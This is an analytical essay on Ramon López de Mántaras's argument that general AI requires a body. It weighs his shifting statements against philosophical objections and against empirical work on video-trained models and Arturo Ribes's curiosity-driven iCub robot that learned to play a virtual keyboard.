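# Ramon López de Mántaras on why general intelligence needs a body

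## What López de Mántaras claims, and how strongly

Ramon López de Mántaras (born 1952) is a Spanish computer scientist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Spain. He founded and directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), where he is now an emeritus research professor, according to Barcelona Metròpolis. He first trained as a physicist, then became known for his work on pattern recognition and case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. He now studies how machines can learn cause and effect and apply what they learn from one task to another, according to the notice for his Barcelona lecture *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* (2026) ("Is artificial intelligence really intelligent?").

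Since at least 2018, López de Mántaras has argued that a machine cannot reach humanlike general intelligence without a body, meaning sensors and motors that let it act on its surroundings and perceive the results. Researchers call having such a body embodiment; he also uses the word "corporeality". It is hard to tell how firmly he holds this view, because his wording ranges from a flat statement of impossibility to an open question.

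### Specific, general, weak and strong AI

Specific AI does one kind of task, while general AI could handle the range of tasks and situations that a person can. López de Mántaras's usual example is the chess program, which he discusses in *The Future of AI*, an essay for OpenMind, the online platform of the Spanish bank BBVA. The program plays at grandmaster level but cannot play checkers, a much simpler game that a human chess player can learn in minutes. Playing checkers requires a separate program. In slides from mid-2024 he still classed all existing AI as specific. That label fits chess programs better than it fits the language models of that year, which could already translate, summarise and write code.

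The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction between weak and strong AI in a 1980 article attacking the field. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and does not merely simulate one. Weak AI programs perform tasks, or help researchers test hypotheses about thinking, without having mental states. López de Mántaras insists that "general" and "strong" do not mean the same thing. He argues that any strong AI would have to be general, but a general AI need not be strong, since a machine might match the breadth of human ability without experiencing anything.

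López de Mántaras's stated claim about bodies concerns general AI, not consciousness, but he does not keep the two questions fully separate. When he asks for machines that grasp meaning, he is asking for something that Searle assigned to strong AI.

### Why both main traditions count as disembodied

The classic case for intelligence without a body comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, they proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines symbols into larger structures and applies processes that create, change, store and compare them. The symbols are physical because they are carried by a material, such as electronic circuits in a computer or neurons in a person. The material doesn't matter as long as it supports the processing.

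The word "necessary" implies that people, being generally intelligent, are physical symbol systems. The word "sufficient" matters more to whether intelligence needs a body, because if symbol processing is enough, a computer in a locked room could be generally intelligent with the right program.

López de Mántaras treats this hypothesis as a conjecture to be settled by experiment, and does not reject it. In *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* ("The new clothes of artificial intelligence"), a 2020 essay in the magazine *Investigación y Ciencia*, he describes the scientific aim of general AI as the attempt to demonstrate the hypothesis for computers. He adds that Newell and Simon never limited symbol processing to manipulating form without meaning. A robot whose symbols get their meaning through its sensors could therefore fit the hypothesis, but what the hypothesis calls "sufficient"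 would then include much more than a program.

Symbolic AI, the tradition that grew out of the hypothesis, works from the top down. Programmers describe the world in languages based on mathematical logic, and the program reasons over those descriptions. Such a program can play chess without eyes or hands. Neural networks work from the bottom up. In the simplest model, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strength, and outputs a 1 if the sum passes a threshold and a 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers. Any symbols in such a network are spread across it rather than written as explicit formulas.

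López de Mántaras groups symbolic AI with neural networks, though they are rival schools in most respects, because neither requires the system to have a body in a real environment. Symbolic AI relies on a programmer's descriptions of the world, while a neural network learns from millions of training examples. He says the same of evolutionary computation, which improves programs by mutating and recombining them.

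López de Mántaras uses "disembodied" to describe how a system gets its information, not which algorithm it runs. He notes that a symbolic program can serve as a robot's reasoning module, and a neural network can too. He disputes the idea that descriptions and data could be enough on their own for general intelligence.

### Between Dreyfus and Brooks

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the pursuit of strong, general AI to the alchemists' hope of turning lead into gold. He argued then that the brain processes information globally and continuously, whereas a computer applies rules to a finite set of discrete data. In later work, drawing on Heidegger's phenomenology, he argued that intelligence depends on a body with needs, desires, pleasures, sufferings and its own ways of moving, and that AI would have to model all of these. López de Mántaras reads him as allowing that strong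 AI is possible in principle, but not with classical symbolic methods.

In 1991 the AI researcher Rodney Brooks argued that an agent that can sense and act does not even need an internal representation of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. In his view, most intelligent behaviour emerges from the interaction between agent and environment, without reasoning. According to López de Mántaras, Brooks admitted some years later that an agent often does need an internal representation to make rational decisions. López de Mántaras gives no reference for this concession, which is a pity because it supports the position he prefers, which combines a body with internal representations.

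López de Mántaras takes less from Dreyfus than his approving tone suggests. When he writes about the body, he mostly means perception and movement. He reports what Dreyfus wrote about needs and desires but does not ask engineers to build them. Other advocates of the body do ask for something like that. *Inteligencia Artificial en el mundo físico* (2024), Fundación Innovación Bankinter's summary of a forum where López de Mántaras and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio both spoke, reports that Damasio traces the limits of AI to its lack of biological life, conscious feelings and homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal state stable.

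López de Mántaras keeps much of symbolic AI. He wants languages for representing knowledge, explicit reasoning about causes, and hybrid systems that combine logic with deep learning. He also wants to connect the internal model to the world rather than discard it, as Brooks early on wanted to do.

### The statements in order

The earliest firmly dated version of the claim is in *Passat, present i futur de la intel·ligència artificial* (2018), the address López de Mántaras gave on 19 February 2018 as a new member of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy. He said that the body gives intelligence its form and that general intelligence is impossible without a body. He also argued that disembodied approaches inevitably produce false problems, and therefore false solutions, because they define tasks abstractly in terms of objects and relations.

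The OpenMind essay states the central claim in English, that "without a body general intelligence cannot exist". The essay is undated, but its newest references are from 2018 and long stretches match the Catalan address, so it probably dates from that year or shortly after. In both texts he infers the claim directly from the observation that people base much of their intelligence on their sensory and motor capacities. But the fact that much of human intelligence depends on a body does not show that all general intelligence must, so the argument has to rest on the explanation he adds afterwards, about how interactions shape abilities.

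López de Mántaras's *Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a third text from the same period, is milder. The journal *Mètode* received it two months before the address and accepted it five months after. It covers much the same ground, but presents the need for a body as one of the strongest criticisms of unembodied models, namely that an agent "would need a body" to experience its environment directly. He does state in his own voice that abstract representations have no semantic content without a body, but the sentence about impossibility does not appear. Since the milder and stronger versions overlap in time, a change of mind is not the obvious explanation for the difference.

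In 2020 López de Mántaras stated the claim as his opinion and made it more precise. He wrote that without a body, neither the abstract representations of symbolic AI nor the internal state of a neural network will be able to acquire semantic content for a machine. This is narrower than "cannot exist" because it is about meaning, but wider than the corresponding sentence of 2018, which covered only the descriptions that programmers write. Near the end of the essay he admits that he cannot imagine what advances an embodied general AI would require, or whether one will ever be possible. He therefore treats a body as necessary but does not claim that it is sufficient.

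The requirement does not appear in *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), an article he wrote two years later for a Catalan technology journal. There he recommends developmental robotics, in which robots learn by exploring as infants do, and the mathematical modelling of cause and effect as possible lines of research on common sense.

By mid-2024 López de Mántaras was posing the claim as a question. In the slides for *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* he writes that deep understanding requires an AI to learn a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict what will happen. He then asks whether it can learn one without a body. The question may be rhetorical, since he follows it by remarking that the big technology companies have projects in embodied AI. He was not being cautious on that slide, where he also writes that generative AI is not the way to general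 AI but quite the opposite.

He took up the subject again at the Future Trends Forum, a two-day meeting of experts in Madrid. Fundación Innovación Bankinter (2022) gives June and December as the forum's regular dates, and the foundation's summary of this edition is from December 2024, so he had spoken by then, probably at that month's meeting. The foundation has published three accounts of what he said, and they do not agree on how strong it was:

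- In the December summary, he proposes giving AI systems bodies with several senses so that they can make progress.
- In Fundación Innovación Bankinter's *Embodied AI* (2025), the full report on the forum, he grants that simulations help but calls physical interaction with the world irreplaceable.
- In the web article Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Physical AI and Common Sense*, he argues that physical AI "could be a fundamental step" towards general intelligence. Elsewhere the article contains the much stronger statement that AI "must have a multisensory body" to truly understand the world, without attributing it to him directly.

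All three are the foundation's paraphrases, so they are weak evidence of exactly how confident he is, although they leave little doubt about his general view.

In his most recent statement, the abstract of his lecture of 18 February 2026, López de Mántaras says he will argue that interacting with the world through a body is important for understanding it. This wording is softer than in 2018, but he does not withdraw the earlier sentence in any of these texts.

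### Four theses in one

"General intelligence needs a body" can mean that having a body is part of what intelligence is, or that an agent must have a body to acquire general intelligence. Two weaker readings are that a body offers the best route to general intelligence, and that only human-like intelligence requires one.

Two imaginary cases show how these claims differ. Suppose a robot spends ten years learning in the world, and engineers then copy its software onto a computer with no sensors or motors. If a body is part of what intelligence is, the copy is no longer intelligent in the full sense. If a body is needed only to acquire intelligence, the copy may keep everything the robot learned. Now suppose a machine reaches the whole range of human ability from text and video alone. Both claims would then be false. A body might still be the best route to intelligence, and human-like intelligence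 might still require one if the machine's intelligence were of a different kind.

Taken literally, the impossibility sentence in the 2018 address and the OpenMind essay fits the thesis that a body is part of what intelligence is. The address offers some further support, since he says there that human cognition is situated and bodily and that nobody should study cognitive abilities in isolation from the senses and movement. But his reason for the sentence is about how cognitive abilities are acquired. The body determines which interactions an agent can have, and those interactions shape its cognitive abilities. That explains how the abilities form but does not show that they would disappear along with the body. The 2020 essay is also about acquisition, since its claim is that internal states cannot *acquire* meaning without a body.

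The 2022 article and most of the forum accounts support only the thesis about the best route, and the question in the 2024 slides is compatible with it. PLATO, a Google DeepMind system, is also compatible with that thesis. He mentions PLATO in the slides, and the foundation's accounts of his talk present it as a model for the embodied approach. PLATO learned basic physical regularities, such as the persistence of objects, by watching videos, without having a body or acting on anything. It may well show that machines benefit from learning as infants do, but it is an odd example to use in support of the view that they need a body.

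He defends the thesis about human-like intelligence at the end of the 2018 texts and again in 2022. He writes that machines, however intelligent they become, will never be the same as people, because mental development depends on interactions with the environment and those interactions depend on the body. In the 2018 versions he explicitly extends this to general AI, so he must think that a general AI could differ from a human mind. This is in tension with the goal he describes in 2022, when he calls common sense crucial for reaching general AI that is indistinguishable from human intelligence. A few pages later, he says that AI will always be different from human intelligence.

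What López de Mántaras's claim amounts to depends on what he means by "general" intelligence. If he means intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, the need for something like a human body is close to true by definition, and engineers learn little from it about machines that do what people do in some other way. If he means breadth of ability, the need for a body is a claim about the world. On that reading, he argues most consistently that a machine must have a body to acquire general intelligence, and a single machine that acquired it from text and images, without a body, would prove him wrong.

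## Why he thinks meaning and common sense require a body

López de Mántaras thinks a machine needs a body for two reasons. First, he argues that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it until it can connect them with what it senses and does. Second, people acquire common sense by living in the world, and he doubts that a machine can get it from data alone.

### The argument from meaning

He does not number his premises, but they come to roughly this:

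1. Manipulating symbols by their shape alone does not produce understanding.
2. A symbol or internal state means something to a machine only if the machine can relate it to what it senses and does.
3. Neither a programmer's descriptions nor training data can replace that relation.
4. General intelligence requires states that mean something to the machine.

If all four are true, a machine without a body cannot be generally intelligent.

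### The Chinese room and the robot

López de Mántaras relies on the Chinese room thought experiment to support his claim that symbol manipulation is not understanding. Searle (1980) directed it at the story-reading programs of the time in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that the man did not eat it, even though the story never says so. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. He receives batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching characters by shape and handing other characters back. He does not know that the people outside treat one batch as a story, another as questions, and his output as answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running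 the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

Critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This answer assumes that nothing in a person can understand Chinese unless the person does, which is what the critics deny. López de Mántaras does not enter this dispute. He wrote in 2020 that time had proved Searle right, and that the room understands Chinese no more than Google Translate understands the texts it translates.

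Searle's answer to another objection, the "robot reply", is a bigger problem for López de Mántaras. The reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see and arms and legs to act, which is close to what López de Mántaras recommends. Searle notes that anyone who proposes this already concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation, since they add causal links to the outside world. He still rejects the proposal. If the man were inside the robot, some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would drive the motors. He would still follow the same kind of rules without knowing what the characters do, and would understand as little as before. Searle thinks understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, or of some other material with equivalent powers, and that sensors and motors do not supply those powers.

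López de Mántaras could accept Searle's verdict and still call a body necessary, since Searle shows at most that a body is not enough. But Searle's argument would not support the need for a body, because he thinks the room lacks something like a brain. Accepting the verdict would also undercut López de Mántaras's view that a robot's symbols get their content when the robot relates them to the signals from its sensors.

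He could instead hold that causal links to the world give symbols meaning, whether or not anyone inside the robot knows about them. That would explain why the robot differs from the room. But then the man's ignorance would not show that the symbols lack meaning, even in the original room. Their meaning would depend on whether they had the right causal links, and a language model's symbols might have those too, through the people who wrote its training text. To accept both Searle's argument and the claim that a robot's symbols can have meaning, López de Mántaras must therefore take from Searle only the limited point that a program is not enough, and argue for the body on other grounds.

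### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against the premise that meaning depends on sensing. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, he describes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or even mental imagery. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his arguments work equally well against the view that thought requires movement.

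The idea that thought doesn't require senses has a medieval forerunner in the philosopher Avicenna's floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, sees nothing, feels no contact between his limbs, and would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers imagines a system without senses that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think it isn't. He finds no such reason in psychology. The evidence suggests that some human concepts, such as red, depend on the senses, but not that all do, and "two" is a likely exception. Even if all human concepts depended on the senses, those of a machine built differently might not.

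A pure thinker could not fully grasp concepts such as red, loud or painful, or know how to ride a bicycle, and it might have only a mathematical conception of space. Language would fill some of these gaps. Chalmers argues that a being whose only sense is its text input could come to think about Barack Obama or water from enough sentences about them, much as people think about things they have only read about.

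In López de Mántaras's defence, Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think. Chalmers argues that a mind without senses is possible in principle, not that he knows how a machine could acquire one. That possibility still counts against the flat statement that general intelligence cannot exist without a body.

### Whether text can connect words to things

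In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more characters. Harnad concluded that symbols need grounding, a link to the things they stand for. López de Mántaras applies the same idea to language models in Barcelona City Council's *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence* (2023). He writes that GPT-4 cannot understand the texts it generates because it has no body, and so no access to the real-world reference points that give words their meaning.

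Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that this confuses different kinds of grounding. A person's concept of football is linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. These links connect internal representations to each other, but don't explain how any of those representations connects to the world. To illustrate, they imagine a device that records everything people sense and every movement they make over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict the next moment of the recordings. The model would link the word "football" to sights and kicks in great detail without ever having acted on anything. Like a language model, it would have only the traces of people's contact with the world.

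On their account, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved it because it carries that information. Language models can meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to people who have. Models can meet the second through fine-tuning, further training in which human raters reward accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so this training favours states that carry information about it.

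In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that turns spoken requests into commands for a robot does not gain reference just because the robot moves. They see more promise in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language, and the robot's posture and actions together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot achieve the right result.

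López de Mántaras could find a reply in Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026). Cojocariu argues that theories that explain meaning by selection became credible by accounting for animals that had to feed and flee. Training selects a language model for adequate language, so the model's connection to the world derives from that of the human raters. Cojocariu infers that no test carried out in language can distinguish real grounding from great verbal skill.

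The objection is strongest where a rater's approval is the only measure of success. It is weaker where a model learns by writing and running programs, since a faulty program crashes whatever anyone thinks of it. People also normally borrow reference from others, as the uranium case shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière have the stronger argument about reference, but they explicitly do not claim that reference amounts to understanding, and López de Mántaras is asking for understanding.

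His own claims make it doubtful that general AI requires understanding. He allows that a general AI need not be strong, and he applies Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to current systems, so he accepts that a machine can have skill without understanding. If general AI does require understanding, machines that lack it must fail in some situations, presumably those unlike their training data. Experiments can test that prediction.

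### What language carries and what it leaves out

Text contains more information about what we sense than the dictionary example suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few colour names with their numerical computer codes. GPT-3 then did well when asked for the codes of other colours. It also handled left, right, north and south in a small grid of text characters, even after the researchers rotated the grid. The relations among colour words in text evidently resemble the relations among colours. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this resemblance is not enough for reference, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

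Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They compared ratings of about 4,442 words by language models from OpenAI and Google with two sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Some ratings covered qualities such as emotional tone, and others covered how strongly people experience a thing through each sense or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory qualities, further off on the senses and furthest off on movement. Models also trained on images did better on the visual ratings.

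López de Mántaras would expect this pattern, and the poor match on movement is the best evidence for his view here. But the improvement from images did not require a body. The study also measured how closely the models' concepts resemble human ones, so it supports the claim that human-like intelligence needs a body more than the claim that broad ability needs one.

The Bankinter Innovation Foundation's account of López de Mántaras's forum talk cites John Locke for the idea that knowledge rests on sensory experience. Locke thought that a person born blind could learn isolated facts about colour but would not understand it. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind participants knew fewer of the isolated facts, being less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups inferred that two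 bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they reasoned alike about objects the researchers had invented. The blind participants had learned how colour works through conversation. Because they had bodies and other senses, the result shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but not that it can make up for all of them.

### The argument from common sense

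López de Mántaras's other argument runs like this:

1. General intelligence requires common sense, including knowledge of cause and effect.
2. People acquire common sense by living in the world.
3. Observed data reveal correlations, which do not show what causes what.
4. To find out what causes what, a machine must act on the world, and for that it needs a body.

General AI needs common sense because, by definition, it must handle everyday situations, and a robot that tried to move a toy train by pushing its string would fail at one. Some machines prove theorems or write software without ever handling a household object, but this doesn't show that general AI can do without common sense.

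The claim that common sense comes from lived experience is more open to dispute, because people also learn common-sense facts by being told. The OpenMind essay states that one must pull a string to drag an object, and that a glass fits in a cupboard but a cupboard does not fit in a glass. A language model can learn both facts from sentences like these. López de Mántaras could answer that people rely on millions of such facts and seldom write down what everybody knows. That is a good objection to compiling a list by hand, but a weaker one to learning from large amounts of text, since stories and instructions depend on such facts even where they do not state them. In the Barcelona City Council article, he says he does not believe that predicting the next word can produce common sense, however large the model, but admits that nobody can say for sure because the models are too opaque.

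### The rooster and the sunrise

López de Mántaras's example of cause and effect is that the sunrise makes the rooster crow, and not the reverse. He says deep learning cannot learn this because it can learn only symmetric functions. Taken literally, his premise is wrong, because a neural network can easily learn an asymmetric relation, such as whether the first of two numbers is the larger. He is right, though, that correlation is symmetric, and a small example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

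Suppose someone looks into a farmyard at 100 random moments around dawn and counts the following:

| | Rooster crowing | Rooster silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sun up | 40 | 10 |
| Sun not up | 10 | 40 |

The rooster was crowing 40 of the 50 times the sun was up, and the sun was up 40 of the 50 times the rooster was crowing, so both rates were 80%.

Suppose sunrise causes crowing. The sun is up half the time, and the rooster crows with probability 0.8 when it is up and 0.2 when it is not. We should then expect both sun and crowing in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of moments, or 40 out of 100, and the other three cells of the table also come out right. Now suppose crowing causes sunrise. The rooster crows half the time, and the sun is up with probability 0.8 when it crows and 0.2 when it does not. The calculation is again 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the whole table is the same. More observations of this kind would therefore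 never show which hypothesis is true.

An experiment can show whether crowing brings up the sun. Someone makes the rooster crow at 50 random moments. If crowing does bring up the sun, the sun should be up at about 40 of them. If it doesn't, the sun should be up at about 25, because it is up half the time anyway. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work López de Mántaras recommends, writes the difference as P(sun | crowing) = 0.8 but P(sun | do(crowing)) = 0.5, where "do" means that someone makes the crowing happen instead of just observing it.

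A count near 25 rules out crowing as the cause of sunrise, but it does not prove that sunrise causes crowing, since a third factor might cause both. To test that, the experimenter would have to change the light, for instance with a lamp in the henhouse, and see whether the crowing changes. The example is simplified, because real roosters also crow before dawn by an internal clock. López de Mántaras is right that correlation alone does not reveal the direction of cause, though statisticians can sometimes infer it from observation if they have more variables or make extra assumptions.

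### Who has to do the experiment

The learner may not need a physical body to intervene. López de Mántaras partly concedes this. In his 2020 essay, he concludes that a robot could not learn to load a dishwasher in a real kitchen, partly because it would break thousands of dishes, and would have to practise in a simulated one. He adds that nobody knew how to build a good enough simulation, which would need the physical properties of every object and surprises such as a child running in. That is a practical difficulty, and it does not show that the body has to be physical. Coelho Mollo and Millière count one virtual agent as fully grounded in its own small world. It moved around a simulated room, learned that an unfamiliar object was called a "dax", and then picked up a dax on request.

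An agent trained in a simulator can learn only the causes and effects that the designers built in, so errors in the simulated physics become errors in what it learns. A program that works on code avoids this problem, because changing a line and rerunning a test is a real intervention with a real result. But what it learns about code may not help it much with physical objects such as string and crockery.

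A stronger objection to the argument is that, although someone must intervene, the learner can rely on records of other people's interventions. Anyone who reads that an experimenter made a rooster crow at midnight and the sky stayed dark can work out that crowing does not cause sunrise. Most people's knowledge of medicine or chemistry comes from such reports. The reports have to distinguish what the experimenter did from what merely happened, but ordinary language does this all the time.

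An agent can learn how to experiment by watching, though it may have to act to discover something new. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained systems only on recordings of an expert's experiments. The systems then ran their own experiments on causal structures that were new to them, although they did need to be able to intervene at that stage. This counts against an objection that a defender of the body could raise, that reading about old experiments does not teach anyone to devise new ones.

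### What machines have learned by watching

López de Mántaras cites PLATO, a system trained on video, in support of his view. PLATO gives each object in a scene an index so it can track the object, and a separate module calculates how the objects affect one another and predicts what will happen next. Its "surprise" is the gap between that prediction and what the video shows. According to Yale Scientific, training on 28 hours of video of physically possible scenes was enough for PLATO to show more surprise at impossible scenes for all five physical concepts tested. It also did well on a separate set of videos made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

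Scientific American's *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World* reports that PLATO did significantly better than a system that watched the same videos but had no built-in knowledge of objects. Neither system had a body, so having a body cannot explain the difference.

Later work suggests that even the built-in objects are optional. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. On IntPhys, a test that pairs possible scenes with impossible ones, it identified the impossible scene 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released in June 2025, the leading video models at the time scored close to chance, while people were nearly always right. Those models hadn't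 learned enough from watching, but that isn't evidence that they needed to act, since a better video model might also match people's scores.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues (2025) went beyond detecting impossible scenes and used a model to control robots. They trained Meta's next model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, together with the arms' movements. Given a picture of the desired result, the model predicts what various movements would lead to and chooses the one that comes closest. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere. People had operated the arms in the training videos by remote control, so the model learned the effects of actions from records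 of what other people did.

Some of López de Mántaras's allies would draw a stronger conclusion from the robot data. In *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), Giuseppe Paolo, Jonas Gonzalez-Billandon and Balázs Kégl argue that the next step towards general intelligence is an agent that perceives, acts, remembers and learns in an environment, and that models trained on fixed data will fall short. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", holds the more moderate view that a body, possibly a virtual one, greatly helps in teaching a machine common sense but is not strictly required. V-JEPA 2 fits Goertzel's view better. The model learned from recorded video before it ever moved anything. It needed data about action before it could control an arm, but very little compared with the amount of video.

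## What his robots learned by acting

While V-JEPA 2 learned to control an arm mostly by watching, López de Mántaras is more interested in robots that learn by trying things, and his group has built some. The one he cites most is a humanoid that learned to play a virtual keyboard by touching it. In 2020 he used a picture of it to illustrate the question of whether there can be a mind without a body. The experiment was part of Arturo Ribes's doctoral thesis, which López de Mántaras supervised with Jesús Cerquides and Yiannis Demiris.

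### Learning in stages

Engineers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, so in developmental robotics they give it ways to learn and let it discover what its body can do, as an infant does. Ribes (2015), in *Incremental Active Learning of Sensorimotor Models in Developmental Robotics*, cites a 2001 paper by Juyang Weng and colleagues as one of the early sources of this idea.

The field borrows its rough plan from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Up to the age of two, infants coordinate their senses with their movements and learn that objects still exist when out of sight. Language and symbolic thinking develop between two and seven, logical reasoning about concrete things between seven and eleven, and abstract reasoning after that. A robot designer following this plan would start with movement and perception and build later abilities on top.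 In one early experiment that Ribes describes, a robot first learned to direct its gaze and then used that skill to learn to point. The psychologist Esther Thelen thought Piaget's scheme was too static. In her view, many processes run at once and at different speeds, and together they only look like stages.

Newborns move without an obvious goal and learn what their movements do. Psychologists call this body babbling. A robot can babble too, but learning from random movement is slow. Many researchers therefore give the robot a kind of curiosity by programming it to prefer actions from which it expects to learn the most. The robot may learn affordances, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for what an object lets an agent do. For example, it can discover that a ball affords rolling by pushing one.

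Some researchers build such robots to learn about children. In *L'éveil des bébés robots* ("The awakening of baby robots"), Oudeyer proposes to study a child's mental development by putting a curious robot in the same learning conditions. Others want more capable machines. A University of Plymouth announcement, *New book reveals the link between robot and child development* (2015), describes an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, that adds numbers by counting on its fingers. The university says the robot's body makes this possible. But pocket calculators add without fingers, so this childlike way of learning arithmetic is not the only one.

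Ribes's experiments all belong to Piaget's first stage. His robots learned which sights or sounds follow from which movements.

### The robot at the keyboard

Ribes placed an iCub in front of a Reactable, a table with a touchscreen. The screen showed a virtual keyboard and a yellow disc, which the robot dragged with one finger. The disc's position determined which note the table played and for how long. A person gave the robot four notes, which it had to find on the keyboard and then play in order and in time.

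Each touch gave the robot a finger position X and a description of the resulting sound S. From these pairs it learned a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of position and sound. Ribes represented the distribution as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters:

p(X,S) = Σᵢ P(cᵢ) p(X,S | cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the i-th cluster and P(cᵢ) is its weight. Each new pair moves nearby clusters toward it, with less effect on clusters that already hold a lot of data. A pair that fits no cluster well starts a new one. The robot could therefore use the model while still learning, without first collecting a large set of examples.

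The same model can predict the sounds to expect from touching a position x, p(S | X = x), or the positions where the robot might find a sound s, p(X | S = s). The distribution over positions can have several peaks, since two keys may play the same note. A method that learned only the average position would send the finger somewhere between the two keys.

The clusters have soft edges and the keys have sharp ones, so some of the positions generated by the model lie just outside the right key. To reduce this problem, the robot draws several positions from p(X | S = s), predicts the sound at each, and keeps only those whose predicted sound is close enough to the target sound.

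### Choosing where to touch next

Each new example took the robot a second or two, because it had to wait for the note to finish, and every arm movement carried some risk of damage. Ribes had the robot use the waiting time to work out which touch it would learn the most from.

He measured this by entropy, the uncertainty in a probability distribution. For a list of possibilities with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

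H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a note is equally likely to be on any of four keys, the entropy is 2 bits. If the robot touches one of these keys, it has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the note, which would reduce the entropy to 0. Otherwise three keys remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The expected entropy after the touch is 0.75 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, a reduction of about 0.81 bits. Touching a key that the robot already knows plays a different note would not reduce the entropy.

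The iCub had to deal with continuous positions instead of a list of keys. Because the entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no simple exact formula, Ribes used an upper bound:

H(X | S = s) ≤ Σᵢ ωᵢ [−log ωᵢ + ½ log((2πe)ᴰ |Cᵢ|)]

The weight ωᵢ is the probability that the sound belongs to cluster i, D is the number of dimensions, and |Cᵢ| grows with the spread of the cluster. The first term in the brackets measures uncertainty about which cluster is right, and the second measures uncertainty about the position within it.

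The robot sampled a set of candidate positions and simulated how a touch at each one would change the model. It scored each candidate by the fall in entropy, Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁, then picked one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

Ribes compared the model after 20, 80 and 200 touches. Early on, the robot missed some of the four notes, and the areas it predicted for the others extended past the edges of the keys. Later it found all four, and the areas narrowed. The robot could also estimate its own accuracy by checking the model's predictions against each other. These estimates were usually too high, but they rose and levelled off with the real accuracy, so they could indicate when the robot was ready to start playing.

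Ribes compared three strategies to test whether choosing touches by entropy helped. The baseline picked a random position from the places where the model currently predicted one of the wanted notes. At first the model had no information about where those notes were, so this amounted to blind search, but the choices improved as the robot learned. The two active strategies used the entropy score. One drew its candidates from the model's general distribution of positions, and the other drew them from the places where the model predicted the wanted notes. Ribes calls the general-distribution strategy the best of the three, because early predictions about where the notes are can mislead the other active strategy.

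He counted how often each strategy for choosing candidates reached 60% precision, meaning that 60% of the positions the model proposed for a note produced it. One strategy did so in 95.0% of runs, and the other two in 58.8% and 55.8%. The entropy score alone therefore did not guarantee an improvement.

### Learning its own reaching errors

The iCub's finger could miss a note even when the robot knew where it was, because cables move its hand, its motors are imprecise, and the calibration between robot and table was not perfect. Ribes therefore had the robot learn a second Gaussian mixture, a model of its own body. Given a starting point, a target and a time allowed for the movement, this model predicts how far the finger will miss the target and how early or late it will arrive.

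The robot used these predictions to correct its aim and to reject movements it could not finish in time. Suppose the next note is due in one second and the robot orders a movement that should take 0.7 seconds. The robot will arrive in time if the delay is less than 0.3 seconds. The body model gives the probability of that, and if the probability is low, the robot can look for another key that plays the same note.

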